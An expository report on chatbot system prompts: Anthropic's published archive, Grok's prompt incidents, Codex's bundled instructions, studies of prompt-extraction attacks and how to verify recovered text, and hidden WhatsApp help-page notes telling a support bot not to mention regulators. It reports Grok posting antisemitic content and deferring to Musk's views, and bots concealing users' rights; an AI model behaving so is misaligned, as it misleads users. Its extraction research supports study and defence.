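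Anthropic now gives each model its own page, with a dated entry for every revision, and it appears to publish quickly. The first entry in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of that model's page, is dated 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic supplies these dates itself, but there is some outside evidence of quick publication. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, and by 18 April Willison had compared its published prompt with the previous model's. Anthropic also keeps the pages for older models up to date. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has entries for 30 October and 9 November, the same days it revised the Opus 5 prompt.

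The archive is most useful for comparing versions. In September 2026 Willison found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics. News had broken within days of this that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. He has one of OpenAI's models summarise such changes, because Claude's prompt might influence how Claude described them.

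Deleted rules are harder to interpret, because the archive shows when Anthropic changed a rule but not why. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it and never to thank them merely for getting in touch. Fable 5.1's prompt dropped these rules. A provider may delete a rule because a newer model behaves well without it, though a suspicious reader might conclude that Anthropic now wants Claude to keep people talking. Willison suggested the first explanation when a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" disappeared from the Opus 4.7 prompt. The ban was back in Fable 5.1's prompt, perhaps because the habit had returned.

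Anthropic's archive also covers much less than a reader might assume. Anthropic publishes only the version used for some chats with web search turned off, and chats with search turned on use others. The archive does not apply to models that developers rent through the programming interface, so it would contain nothing about Fern even if Fern ran on Claude. It also has no entries for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had cut Claude Code's prompt by 80% (reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*), nobody could look up the removed rules on its website.

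People who want the whole text therefore still turn to leaks. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) used changes between prompts to study product decisions. He worked from the copy in the system_prompts_leaks collection, although Anthropic has a page for the same model. Supporters of publication can reply that a partial text is better than none, provided the company marks the gaps. Anthropic's page mentions the unpublished versions, but a reader who finds no rule on a subject in the archive can't conclude that Claude has none.

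### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI began publishing after an embarrassment. In May 2025 Grok posted a slew of unprompted replies on the social network X about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt. According to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the company then put Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised to publish them there from then on. Among other things, they described Grok as "extremely skeptical".

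The release was consistent with what Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, had written about an earlier prompt change that an employee made without asking anyone. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see "what it is we're asking Grok to do". He later deleted the post.

In July Grok began posting antisemitic tropes and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison searched the public files for the cause. His best guess was a pair of instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. On 12 July xAI blamed different text, including a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the published prompts or their history.

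A careful reader relying on the public files had found the wrong instructions, though they had a similar theme. Outsiders also had to take xAI's word for the missing text, which publication should have made unnecessary. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating the files inadequate and urged the company to update them automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

Even a complete and current file would not reveal some behaviour. Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. By xAI's account, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but, as a product of xAI, could look up what the company or Musk had said. This behaviour could have arisen without any written instruction to search for Musk's views. The programmer Ian Bicking similarly argued that a small change to the prompt would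 not make other companies' models produce language like that in the antisemitic posts. If Bicking was right, part of the cause was how xAI had trained the model, which no published prompt would have revealed.

xAI did publish its next fix. By 15 July its files on GitHub contained a new rule that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

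It is less clear how well xAI has kept its promise since then. xAI lists the collection, grok-prompts, among its public projects. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in an index of open-source software, describes files for the main assistant, for summaries of longer searches and for a feature called "Grok Explain". A listing does not show that the files match what Grok receives today, and the events of July 2025 are a good reason not to assume they do. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, but he did not explain why he left out xAI.

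### Instructions that come with the program

By that account OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's prompts either. But Codex, its programming assistant, runs partly on the user's computer, and OpenAI publishes the source code of that part, including its instructions. In April 2026 these included a rule that GPT-5.5 must never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Willison has compared rules like this to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did the thing they forbid.

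The same month, OpenAI added a feature that keeps Codex working until it determines that it has reached a goal or has used up its token budget. In the source code, Willison found two files of instructions that seemed to implement most of the feature. Codex adds them automatically at the end of a turn.

Codex inserts the published files itself, so nobody has to remember to update a separate public copy, which was the problem xAI had in July 2025. A user who runs the published version knows what those files add to the context. Mistral, a French AI company, did the same in December 2025 with its programming assistant Vibe. It gave each of the main tools its own file of instructions, so Vibe makes public the kind of tool descriptions that Anthropic leaves out.

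Even this kind of publication is incomplete, because the files on the user's computer do not show the system message that OpenAI's server adds.

### Letting the chatbot look things up

Publishing system prompts helps people who read them, but most users never will. They ask the chatbot instead. A provider can improve the chatbot's answers by having it read the official documentation first.

In October 2025 Willison asked Claude Code why one of his hooks (commands that the program runs automatically at set moments) had not triggered. Anthropic's system prompt instructed the model to consult the documentation whenever a user asked what Claude Code could do, asked "can you" questions or asked how to use a particular feature. So the model fetched an index of the documentation from Anthropic's website, then two pages about hooks, which put the current official description into its context. It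 compared this description with Willison's settings and found that they pointed to the wrong location for the command. Willison knew of the instruction because he had intercepted the system prompt, so this account of it does not depend on the model's own report.

Looking up the documentation prevents mistakes that come from old training data and makes the model less likely to invent an answer. Replit's agent would probably have been right about rollback if it had read the company's quick-start guide. Claude Code also displays the address of each page it fetches, so users can see whether it looked anything up before answering.

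The model can still fail to recognize that a question is about the product, for example when a user panicking over a lost database asks only whether the data is gone. It can also miss the relevant line in a long page. One of the two pages that Claude Code fetched for Willison was 2.2 megabytes, more than 200 times the size of the other.

The documentation may also be wrong or incomplete. Oakhill's help page leaves out seasons, so Fern could read it and wrongly conclude that there is no season option. No manual contains the reason X suspended Grok's account on a particular day.

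When a chatbot looks itself up, its answer depends heavily on the source. Grok 4 also looked itself up when users asked for its surname, but it searched the open web and returned a meme. xAI responded by telling Grok not to trust third-party sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. Anthropic limited Claude Code to its own documentation, which is much less likely to contain strangers' jokes.

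Willison wished that ChatGPT and the Claude chat app would adopt the same method. Anthropic still uses a version of it in Claude Code, whose documentation lists a built-in helper for questions about the program's features. The latest published prompt for Opus 5 still describes Claude as having no access to documentation, but that version is for chats without web search. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* shows an unconfirmed leaked text that requires Claude to search Anthropic's documentation before answering questions about products. The two texts are compatible, because Anthropic says it uses different prompts when search is on.

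Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also told Claude that the list of tools it can see is only partial, and that it should search for a suitable tool before saying it lacks an ability. This should reduce false denials. It also means that a list of tools obtained by asking Claude may accurately copy the context and still leave out tools that Claude could use.

### Checking a published prompt

Readers usually can't see whether the prompt on a provider's website matches what the server sends to the model. Comparing it with leaked copies helps, and these comparisons mostly support Anthropic's published texts. But a leaked copy may itself come from the published text, if a forger copied it or a web search retrieved it.

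In July 2025, Willison could not tell whether a user's screenshot showed the real system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok. He noted that Grok might have searched the web and found the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4 instead. When a provider publishes the prompt for one product, self-reports about related products can therefore become slightly harder to trust.

Automatic updates of the kind Willison proposed for Grok would prevent a company from forgetting to update its published instructions. They would not stop it from also sending the model unpublished instructions, and ruling that out would take an inspection by someone with access to the servers.

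### Helping people evade the rules

Critics also object that publishing a rule helps people get round it, as with Fern's rule about strong weedkillers. But that rule was already weak because it relied on the customer's word. A shop that took the matter seriously would use its server to check that the customer had a trade account, and could then publish the rule without losing anything.

Not every rule has such a substitute, and Anthropic accepts part of the objection. In its published prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic tells Claude to state the principle when it declines a request for child-safety reasons, but not to explain which cues it noticed or where the line is, because that would teach people how to rephrase the request. Anthropic still published the child-safety rules themselves.

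Anthropic draws a similar line in its prompt for Opus 5, which names the six reminders that the company may add to a conversation. The prompt explains what one of them is for but doesn't give their wording or exact triggers. This way, a provider can tell users that a safeguard exists without describing how it works.

It is unknown whether publication has led to more abuse, and Anthropic's pages give no figures. But the company has kept publishing for more than two years and has added more detailed safety rules in that time, so it presumably considers the risk acceptable. Providers that regard their prompts as trade secrets also have a commercial reason not to publish them.

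## How to tell recovered text from invention

A chatbot asked for its hidden instructions may copy them or invent convincing ones. When nobody outside the company has the original, people disagree about whether to believe a posted text. Its credibility depends on which checks it has passed, and the easiest checks are also the weakest.

### Five kinds of check

The table lists the main checks from strongest to weakest.

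| Check | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The provider confirms the text | The text came from the provider | A general confirmation rarely covers every sentence |
| Someone compares it with an authentic copy | Which words are right, wrong or missing | The copy may belong to another version or product |
| Independent people recover the same text | One person did not make it up, and the chatbot probably didn't either | They may have copied each other or a public source |
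| One person gets the same text repeatedly | The chatbot's answer is stable | Models also repeat habits and mistakes |
| The text sounds right | Very little | Invented prompts usually sound right too |

Confirmation from the provider is the strongest evidence that a recovered text is real, because the provider knows what its software sent to the model. It is most convincing when the provider wanted to keep the text secret, as Microsoft did with the Bing rules. But providers rarely check a leaked text line by line, so an authentic copy is a better guide to the exact wording.

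Agreement between people who worked separately ranks above agreement between one person's answers because it also guards against a hoax.

Large studies must rely on the weaker checks for most cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* covers 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. When the researchers could reach a developer, they asked whether the recovered text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they sent the application the same request ten times. They counted the prompt as leaked if text with the same meaning came back at least seven times and two researchers who read the logs separately both accepted it.

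By these rules, 1,064 of the applications, or 89%, leaked their prompts. The researchers wrote to only 368 developers, so most of the cases probably rested on the second rule. The two reviewers could reject replies that obviously weren't prompts, but without the originals they could only judge whether the others were plausible. A chatbot can also repeat an invented prompt with the same meaning seven times out of ten. The total may still be roughly right, because every application the researchers chose had a hidden prompt to disclose.

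### What agreement is worth

Suppose someone asks Fern, the invented garden-shop assistant, for its instructions twice and gets two answers that match. How far this should raise their confidence depends on how often real text would match and how often invented text would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the two:

P(real | match) = P(real) × P(match | real) / [P(real) × P(match | real) + P(invented) × P(match | invented)]

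P(real) is the person's confidence that the text is real before seeing the match, and P(match | real) is the chance of a match if the text is real. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the person starts at even odds and real text matches 90% of the time.

If the answers share only a theme, such as being friendly and helping customers choose plants, invented text might match 60% of the time, because almost any made-up prompt for a garden shop would include that theme. Confidence then rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If they share a long passage word for word, including the rule about the spring sale and its date, invented text might match only 1% of the time, and confidence rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%.

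| What matches | Chance if real | Chance if invented | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theme | 90% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| A long passage, word for word | 90% | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Long exact matches therefore count for much more than shared themes, even for someone who starts out sceptical.

Models often paraphrase, so 90% may be too high an estimate of how often real text would match word for word. If it matched exactly only half the time, a match would still raise confidence that the text is real from 50% to 98%. A failure to match would lower it only to about 34%, so two differently worded answers don't prove that the model invented the text.

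The formula also has only two categories, "real" and "invented". But a model can repeat a long passage exactly because the passage was in its training data or on a web page it has just read. An exact match is strong evidence that the text exists somewhere, but not that the provider put it in this chatbot's context.

Further matching answers may not be new evidence, because they can all come from the same tendency in the model. Five matches in theme would raise confidence from 50% to 88% only if the answers were independent. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that change with the wording of a question from errors that a model repeats however the question is worded. It links the first kind to uncertainty and the second to myths, misconceptions and partial knowledge picked up in training. Rewording the question can therefore expose only the first kind.

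Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's repeated answers are correct. Fifty-three people each put a set of questions to OpenAI models, asking each question 50 times. One set came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

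Agreement was a better guide on a mathematics competition whose answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, in all six combinations of model and instructions that Ding compared. This fits the example with Fern, since the same wrong answer is more likely to be repeated by accident with four options than with a thousand. But the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of the questions concerned hidden prompts, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025.

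Different models can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Two chatbots that report the same instruction may therefore just have learned the same idea of what such instructions contain.

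### A score for recovered text

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers gave known prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and nine smaller open models, recovered text from the models, and tested whether agreement among the recovered texts was enough to identify the accurate copies. The prompts were instructions written by a language model, first messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and entries from a public list of chatbot roles, such as food critic.

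A recovered text was an exact match if it contained every sentence of the real prompt word for word. A looser standard allowed small differences:

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the real prompt ≥ 0.9

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The researchers recovered between 68% and 95% of prompts by the looser standard, depending on the model. For GPT-4, they recovered 86% of prompts by that standard but only 63% exactly.

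They then built a score for cases where nobody has the original. For each hidden prompt they gathered answers to a range of differently worded requests. They trained a second, smaller language model on 16,000 examples made from practice prompts. It reads one recovered text together with the others from the same chatbot, and estimates how much of the real prompt that text contains. If *e* is the text in question, the score is

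P(*e*) = the average of *f*(*e* | the other recovered texts),

where *f* is the smaller model's estimate and the average is over eight random orderings of the other texts. A sentence that turns up in answer after answer should raise the score, while a sentence that appears only once is more likely to be an invention. The researchers kept the text with the highest score, and treated a score above 90% as a confident result.

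Precision is the share of these confident results that were correct. It was above 90% for five of the six models in the main comparison and 80% for the sixth, Alpaca-7B. This is good evidence that agreement can identify real prompts under the test's conditions.

Those conditions were favourable. Most of the recovered texts were accurate, so accepting every text from GPT-4 would have been right 86% of the time. Precision could be much lower for a chatbot that usually refuses or makes something up. Every model in the test also had a prompt to disclose, so the experiment didn't show how consistent answers from a model without one would score.

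In a later revision, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to commercial chatbots, noting that outsiders generally can't verify the results. Claude 3 Sonnet was a partial exception because a copy of its prompt from 4 March 2024 was public. The recovered texts gave the date as 13 March. These texts agreed closely with each other and mostly with the public copy, but all of them lacked the same three sentences and included an extra one saying that Claude could not open links or videos.

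The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in between, which would explain both the missing sentences and the new one. A model might skip the same sentences every time, but it would be odd for it to also add the same new sentence every time. The change is still an inference, and agreement between the recovered texts can't settle whether it happened.

The texts from ChatGPT and Google's Bard show why the content of a match matters. Four texts from ChatGPT all gave the date as 1 November 2023 and the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2022. The date very likely came from the context, as GPT-5's did. Four from Bard described a large Google model that was trained on a massive amount of text and could write poems, code and emails. Only two listed the same abilities in the same order. Zhang and colleagues counted the Bard texts as consistent too, but a model could write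 such a description of itself without any hidden text to copy.

### Success on all 41 models

Zheng and colleagues relied far more heavily on agreement between answers in *Just Ask*, which also tested instructions not to disclose. They questioned 41 models and measured how similar each model's answers were when they repeated a request and when they asked in different ways. They averaged the two similarities and counted an average of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction, which all 41 models reached.

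Every model passed this test at the cut-off of 0.7, so it doesn't separate good results from bad ones. The researchers chose that cut-off after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, and the pass rate depends heavily on it. At 0.80, 73% of the models would have passed, and at 0.85 only 46%.

The researchers reported a 100% success rate, but they judged only 2% of the texts, from one model (Grok), to be verbatim. They put another 29% in a middle group, with specific rules and a detailed structure. The remaining 68% counted as successes even though they contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest.

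An example in the study's appendix shows how this happens. Two answers from an unnamed model say, in different words, that a company created it, that it tries to be helpful, safe and truthful, and that it declines harmful or illegal requests. In terms of the Fern example, the answers match in theme. Their similarity is 0.891, which the researchers describe as a successful extraction with high confidence, but almost any chatbot could give both answers, with or without a system prompt.

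The study also reports that 96% of the recovered texts mention avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% honesty, and concludes that nearly the whole industry has adopted these principles in its prompts. The figures could equally mean that models have learned to describe AI assistants this way. They may well have learned it in training designed to make them helpful, harmless and honest. If so, the principles are real, but the models may have invented the prompts that contain them.

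### Models that name the wrong developer

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI at least once, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. Baidu's ERNIE model named "OpenCore AI". Six of the 11 never gave the right answer. Three corrected their answers after the researchers told them which service they were running on, so those corrections are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

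Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gave StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the wording of the question. It still passed, with an agreement score of 0.770. The score compares whole texts, and a wrong company name changes only a few words of a long answer.

Other researchers have found similar mistakes. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes several kinds, including claiming to be another model, claiming another model's abilities and naming the wrong creator. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that misidentified their developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Zheng and colleagues suspect that developers trained such models partly on text from better-known ones. A model trained on thousands of answers beginning "I am ChatGPT" could repeat the claim consistently.

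A model's behaviour can give some independent evidence of its identity. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues set up 60 services on six known models. They guessed which model each service used by giving the recovered prompt to all six and comparing their replies with the service's own. They were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The method needs a fairly good copy of the prompt and a list of candidates that includes the right model, but it doesn't rely on asking the model what it is.

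### Was there a prompt to recover?

The wrong names also cast doubt on whether the text came from real system prompts, because a company would hardly introduce its own model as a competitor's. The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies and normally leaves the system prompt for the developer to write. If the researchers left it blank, some of the models may have had no hidden text to disclose.

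This is an inference that the study doesn't settle, but several details support it. Of the 41 models, 29 have publicly downloadable weights or are community-made variants, and such models can run without any instructions. The texts contain only generic guidelines in 68% of cases, as one would expect if the models were describing their trained behaviour. The researchers suggest that models have learned to describe their instructions instead of quoting them, but a model with no instructions would have nothing to quote.

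In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 described its identity and principles but denied that there was any document it could quote word for word. The denial may well have been true, since Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to models accessed through its API. The researchers recorded only a partial result for that attempt, but they kept trying and counted Opus 4.5 as a success with a score of 0.874.

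But some rented models do receive hidden text, such as the date that Willison found in GPT-5. Grok also gave the researchers policy text that closely resembled a published prompt. So the answer probably differs from model to model, and a single success rate for all 41 does not show the difference.

### The checks against authentic text

Zheng and colleagues compared some of their results with authentic text. Their copy of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published on GitHub. The copy included the right markup, a principle of maximal truthfulness and details about a paid subscription. This makes it unlikely that Grok invented the text, although Grok could have learned parts of it from the published version.

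The closest match was for a component of Claude Code that explores a user's files. Claude Code runs partly on the user's computer, and an outside group had taken the component's instructions from the installed program. The recovered copy scored 0.94 against them. Both texts forbid the component from creating, changing or deleting files, in largely the same words. This is among the best evidence in the study, because the comparison text didn't come from a chatbot.

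Two programming assistants have public source code, so their recovered prompts can be checked against the real ones. The prompt recovered from Google's Gemini CLI had a similarity score of 0.872, and the one from OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 0.671. Two generic self-descriptions scored 0.891 against each other, so such descriptions can resemble each other more than a recovered prompt resembles its original.

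All these comparisons involve products that are known to have hidden instructions. They are evidence that a chatbot can disclose real instructions, but they can't show that the agreement test would reject an invented prompt. To check that, someone would have to ask the same questions of models running with an empty system prompt and measure how well the answers agreed. If most of those models also scored above 0.7, the 100% success rate would be very weak evidence that the recovered text was real.

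The researchers' third argument is that the recovered texts follow the known structure of production prompts. They say that 91% contain explicit statements of priority, but their detailed results mark a priority order for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if the 91% figure is right, it would show only that the texts are plausible, since a model trained on text about prompts could produce the same structure.

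They also report that agreement and accuracy rose together in tests where they had written the hidden prompt themselves, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had built those prompts from each model's earlier answers about its identity and guidelines. A model that ignored the hidden prompt and gave its usual description of itself would still have scored well on both measures.

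The researchers write in the body of the paper that their checks confirm the recovered texts are genuine. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they write that when no public original exists, the score measures agreement between attempts "rather than accuracy". Most of the 41 models have only this kind of score.

### When similarity scores mislead

Even with an authentic copy of the instructions, people have to decide how to measure how closely the recovered text matches it, and a single score can hide an important change.

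*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of a sentence that tells an assistant to look in the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One version tells the assistant to refuse to do each of these things. The other keeps the original meaning but changes the wording and format. The researchers scored both versions with four common measures, on which a higher score means a closer match to the original.

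| Measure | Instruction reversed | Meaning kept, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The reversed instruction scores higher than the faithful restatement on all four measures. The first three mainly measure shared words and phrases, and the reversed sentence keeps nearly all of them. BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words in context, which helps with synonyms, but the reversed sentence still scores 96.72 and the restatement only 86.53. The restatement's different format probably also lowered its scores.

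The looser standard that Zhang and colleagues used has the same weakness. One of their prompts told the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The recovered text left out "or equal to" and still counted as a success, with 90.9% of the tokens recovered. A service following the recovered version would mislabel 0.5.

Li and colleagues propose counting how many of the prompt's key terms, such as the assistant's role, operations and restrictions, appear in a recovered text. They tried this on 150 prompts given to GPT-4o. Texts from one earlier extraction method averaged 80.44 on BERTScore but contained fewer than 5% of the key terms. Texts from the researchers' own method averaged 82.84 and contained 31%, so the BERTScores alone would make the two methods look about equally good.

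Counting key terms can also miss a change in meaning. The reversed calendar instruction still contains "calendar", "meetings" and "summary", so a count of those three words would not detect the reversal. A person comparing the texts would immediately notice "refuse".

Longer prompts are harder to copy accurately. Li and colleagues found that a standard extraction method did steadily worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and included more tools and rules. Zhang and colleagues had found almost no effect of length, but most of their prompts were short. High accuracy on a prompt of a few sentences is therefore weak evidence that a text as long as the one attributed to Claude Opus 5 is accurate.

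Another approach is to give the recovered text to the same model and compare its behaviour with the original chatbot's. Li and colleagues sent both a set of ordinary questions and measured how similar the replies were. This is a useful check on the instructions that affect most conversations, but it would probably miss Fern's rule about the spring sale, which only changes an answer when a customer asks about prices before 1 March.

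## How far actual instructions differ from the published documentation

Someone with an accurate copy of a chatbot's instructions can compare it with what the provider tells customers and with what the chatbot does. Fern's tool description includes a season option that Oakhill's help page leaves out, so the instructions differ from the documentation. If the drawing software no longer supports seasons, the instructions also differ from the product. In that case the help page is less complete than the hidden text but gives customers a more accurate idea of what they can get.

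### What the hidden text is mostly about

Most of the text in leaked prompts resembles a technical manual, though people often read them to find out what values a company has given its chatbot. Patsakis and colleagues split their 407 prompts from 62 companies into roughly paragraph-sized blocks, and a program assigned each block to the category whose typical words it matched best. About 58% of the words were in blocks about tools and how to call them, 12% in blocks about formatting and style, and only 5% in blocks about safety. For programming assistants and other agents, the share for tools was above 80%.

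The most strongly worded rules follow the same pattern. Of the 4,725 lines containing words such as "never" or "critical", 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content.

The exact shares are uncertain because the program labelled only 35 of 48 sample blocks correctly, including four of six for tools and four of six for safety. The researchers also scored the sample automatically instead of asking independent readers. Still, if a third of the text labelled as tool instructions belonged elsewhere, tools would account for about 39% of the words, far more than 5%.

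The program also puts each block in a single category, even if the block covers several subjects. A rule like the one against admitting copyright infringement, which Willison found among Claude's search instructions, could therefore be counted only as a tool instruction. Word counts measure how much space instructions take up, but a single sentence can matter more to users than pages on how to call a search engine.

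### Five published prompts and their leaked counterparts

Anthropic's archive of published prompts allowed the researchers to measure the gap directly for five Claude models.

| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
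| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

On average, safety made up 34.5% of the published text but only 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools' share rose from 17.1% to 57.2%. Multiplying the averages suggests that the leaked prompts still contain more text about safety, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100 in a published prompt. Safety's share falls because text about tools grows much more, from about 500 words to more than 11,000. Someone who reads only the published version will therefore think safety takes up far more of Claude's instructions than it apparently does.

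Containment, in the last column, is the share of the published text's five-word sequences that also appear in the leak.

Fern's rule "Do not mention the spring sale before 1 March" has nine words, which form five sequences of five consecutive words. If a leaked copy began with "Never" instead of "Do not", three of the five sequences would still match, so containment would be 60%. If the copy instead said "summer" for "spring", eight of the nine words would still be right, but containment would be zero because "spring" is in all five sequences.

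A low score can therefore come from light rewording as well as from invented text. The 38% for Sonnet 4.6 might mean that the leaked file came from another version of the prompt, that the model paraphrased, or that someone edited the text, but it is unclear from the study which. Leaving this pair out barely changes the average lengths, which become about 3,130 and 19,400 words.

Containment also shows only that four of the leaks include most of what Anthropic published. It can't confirm that the roughly 17,000 extra words in each are authentic. If they are, the published version differs mainly by leaving text out. These figures don't show the published text contradicting the hidden text. The hidden settings in GPT-5 were a similar omission, since OpenAI had announced the levels without the numbers.

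Leaks are less useful for showing how instructions change. Anthropic added and removed an average of 1,319 words from one dated version of its published prompts to the next for Sonnet models, and 1,424 for Opus models. In a series of leaked Claude prompts covering a similar period, the average was 15,049 words, more than ten times as many.

Some of the difference is expected, because the leaked texts are several times longer and tool descriptions may change more often than other text. But contributors may also have had different features switched on, or may have recovered more of the text at some times than at others. Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the leaked series as evidence of how unstable the leaks are, not of how often Anthropic rewrites its prompts. This also weakens the argument that a rival's leaked copy would soon be out of date.

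All five pairs come from one company, and the four collections contained no comparable archive from any other. How much other providers leave out is unknown.

### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

One added sentence can matter more than thousands of words about tools. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt had a new instruction to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk had been promoting Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". A user who asked who was spreading misinformation would have had no way of knowing that Grok had been instructed to disregard some of the evidence.

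xAI confirmed the instruction. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports the explanation that xAI's Igor Babuschkin gave: an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking that it would help. Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. According to The Decoder (2025), Babuschkin also called the change "obviously not in line with our values".

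The confirmation establishes that the sentence was real, but only xAI has explained how it got there, and the company had good reason to blame one employee. Even if its explanation is true, one person could change what a widely used chatbot said about the company's owner, and nobody at xAI noticed the change before users did.

Babuschkin said the episode showed that the system was working, because xAI left its prompts open to users. But the company had not yet started publishing them, so users could discover the rule only if someone looked for it.

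### The notes in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 people could read a chatbot's hidden instructions without asking a chatbot. Redact, a company that makes software for deleting personal data online, found text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on the screen. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. The code around the blocks contained a label with the letters "LLM", which Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, says stands for large language model.

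Most of the notes were routine. Some described paid plans or pointed to the right support page, and one told the chatbot never to suggest that a user enter a false age.

A more troubling note, on the page about deleting an account, instructed the chatbot to explain the wait for automatic deletion and not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. WhatsApp users can delete an account only in the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the account automatically. This takes 30 days once the account is deactivated, and otherwise generally 120 days without use, or 365 in the United States. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they have the right to complain to a data protection authority, and names the Irish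 Data Protection Commission.

Under another note, on the page about reporting and blocking, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) once a user had mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. This applied even if the user had brought up the laws.

WhatsApp spokesperson Joshua Breckman told WIRED that the notes were instructions for the company's support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which WhatsApp had fixed. The company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and not to offer legal advice.

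Avoiding legal advice is a reasonable aim for the note about lawsuits, which also referred users to a qualified legal professional. It is a weaker reason for the note about regulators. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that telling people a supervisory authority exists isn't legal advice.

InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that WIRED's journalists also checked the text themselves and found the notes in the code of archived pages from 9 October. The Internet Archive's copy of the account-deletion page from 18 October no longer contains them. This agrees with Redact's own checks, which found the notes still there on the evening of 15 October and gone by early on the 18th.

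The evidence for the wording is better than for almost any recovered prompt, because WhatsApp's server sent the text, an independent archive kept a dated copy, and the company confirmed what the notes were for. The text did not come from a chatbot, which could have paraphrased it or made it up. Redact sells deletion software and may benefit from such a story, but anyone can open the archived page.

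The notes also complicate the advice that chatbots should read a product's official documentation before answering questions about it, because a customer and a chatbot that opened the same WhatsApp help page would have received different text.

Redact did not test the chatbot's answers, so it is unknown whether the chatbot followed the notes. The notes have been removed from the pages, but WhatsApp could still be supplying them to the chatbot in another way, since the bug the company described was in how they became visible.

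### Why an instruction is not proof of behaviour

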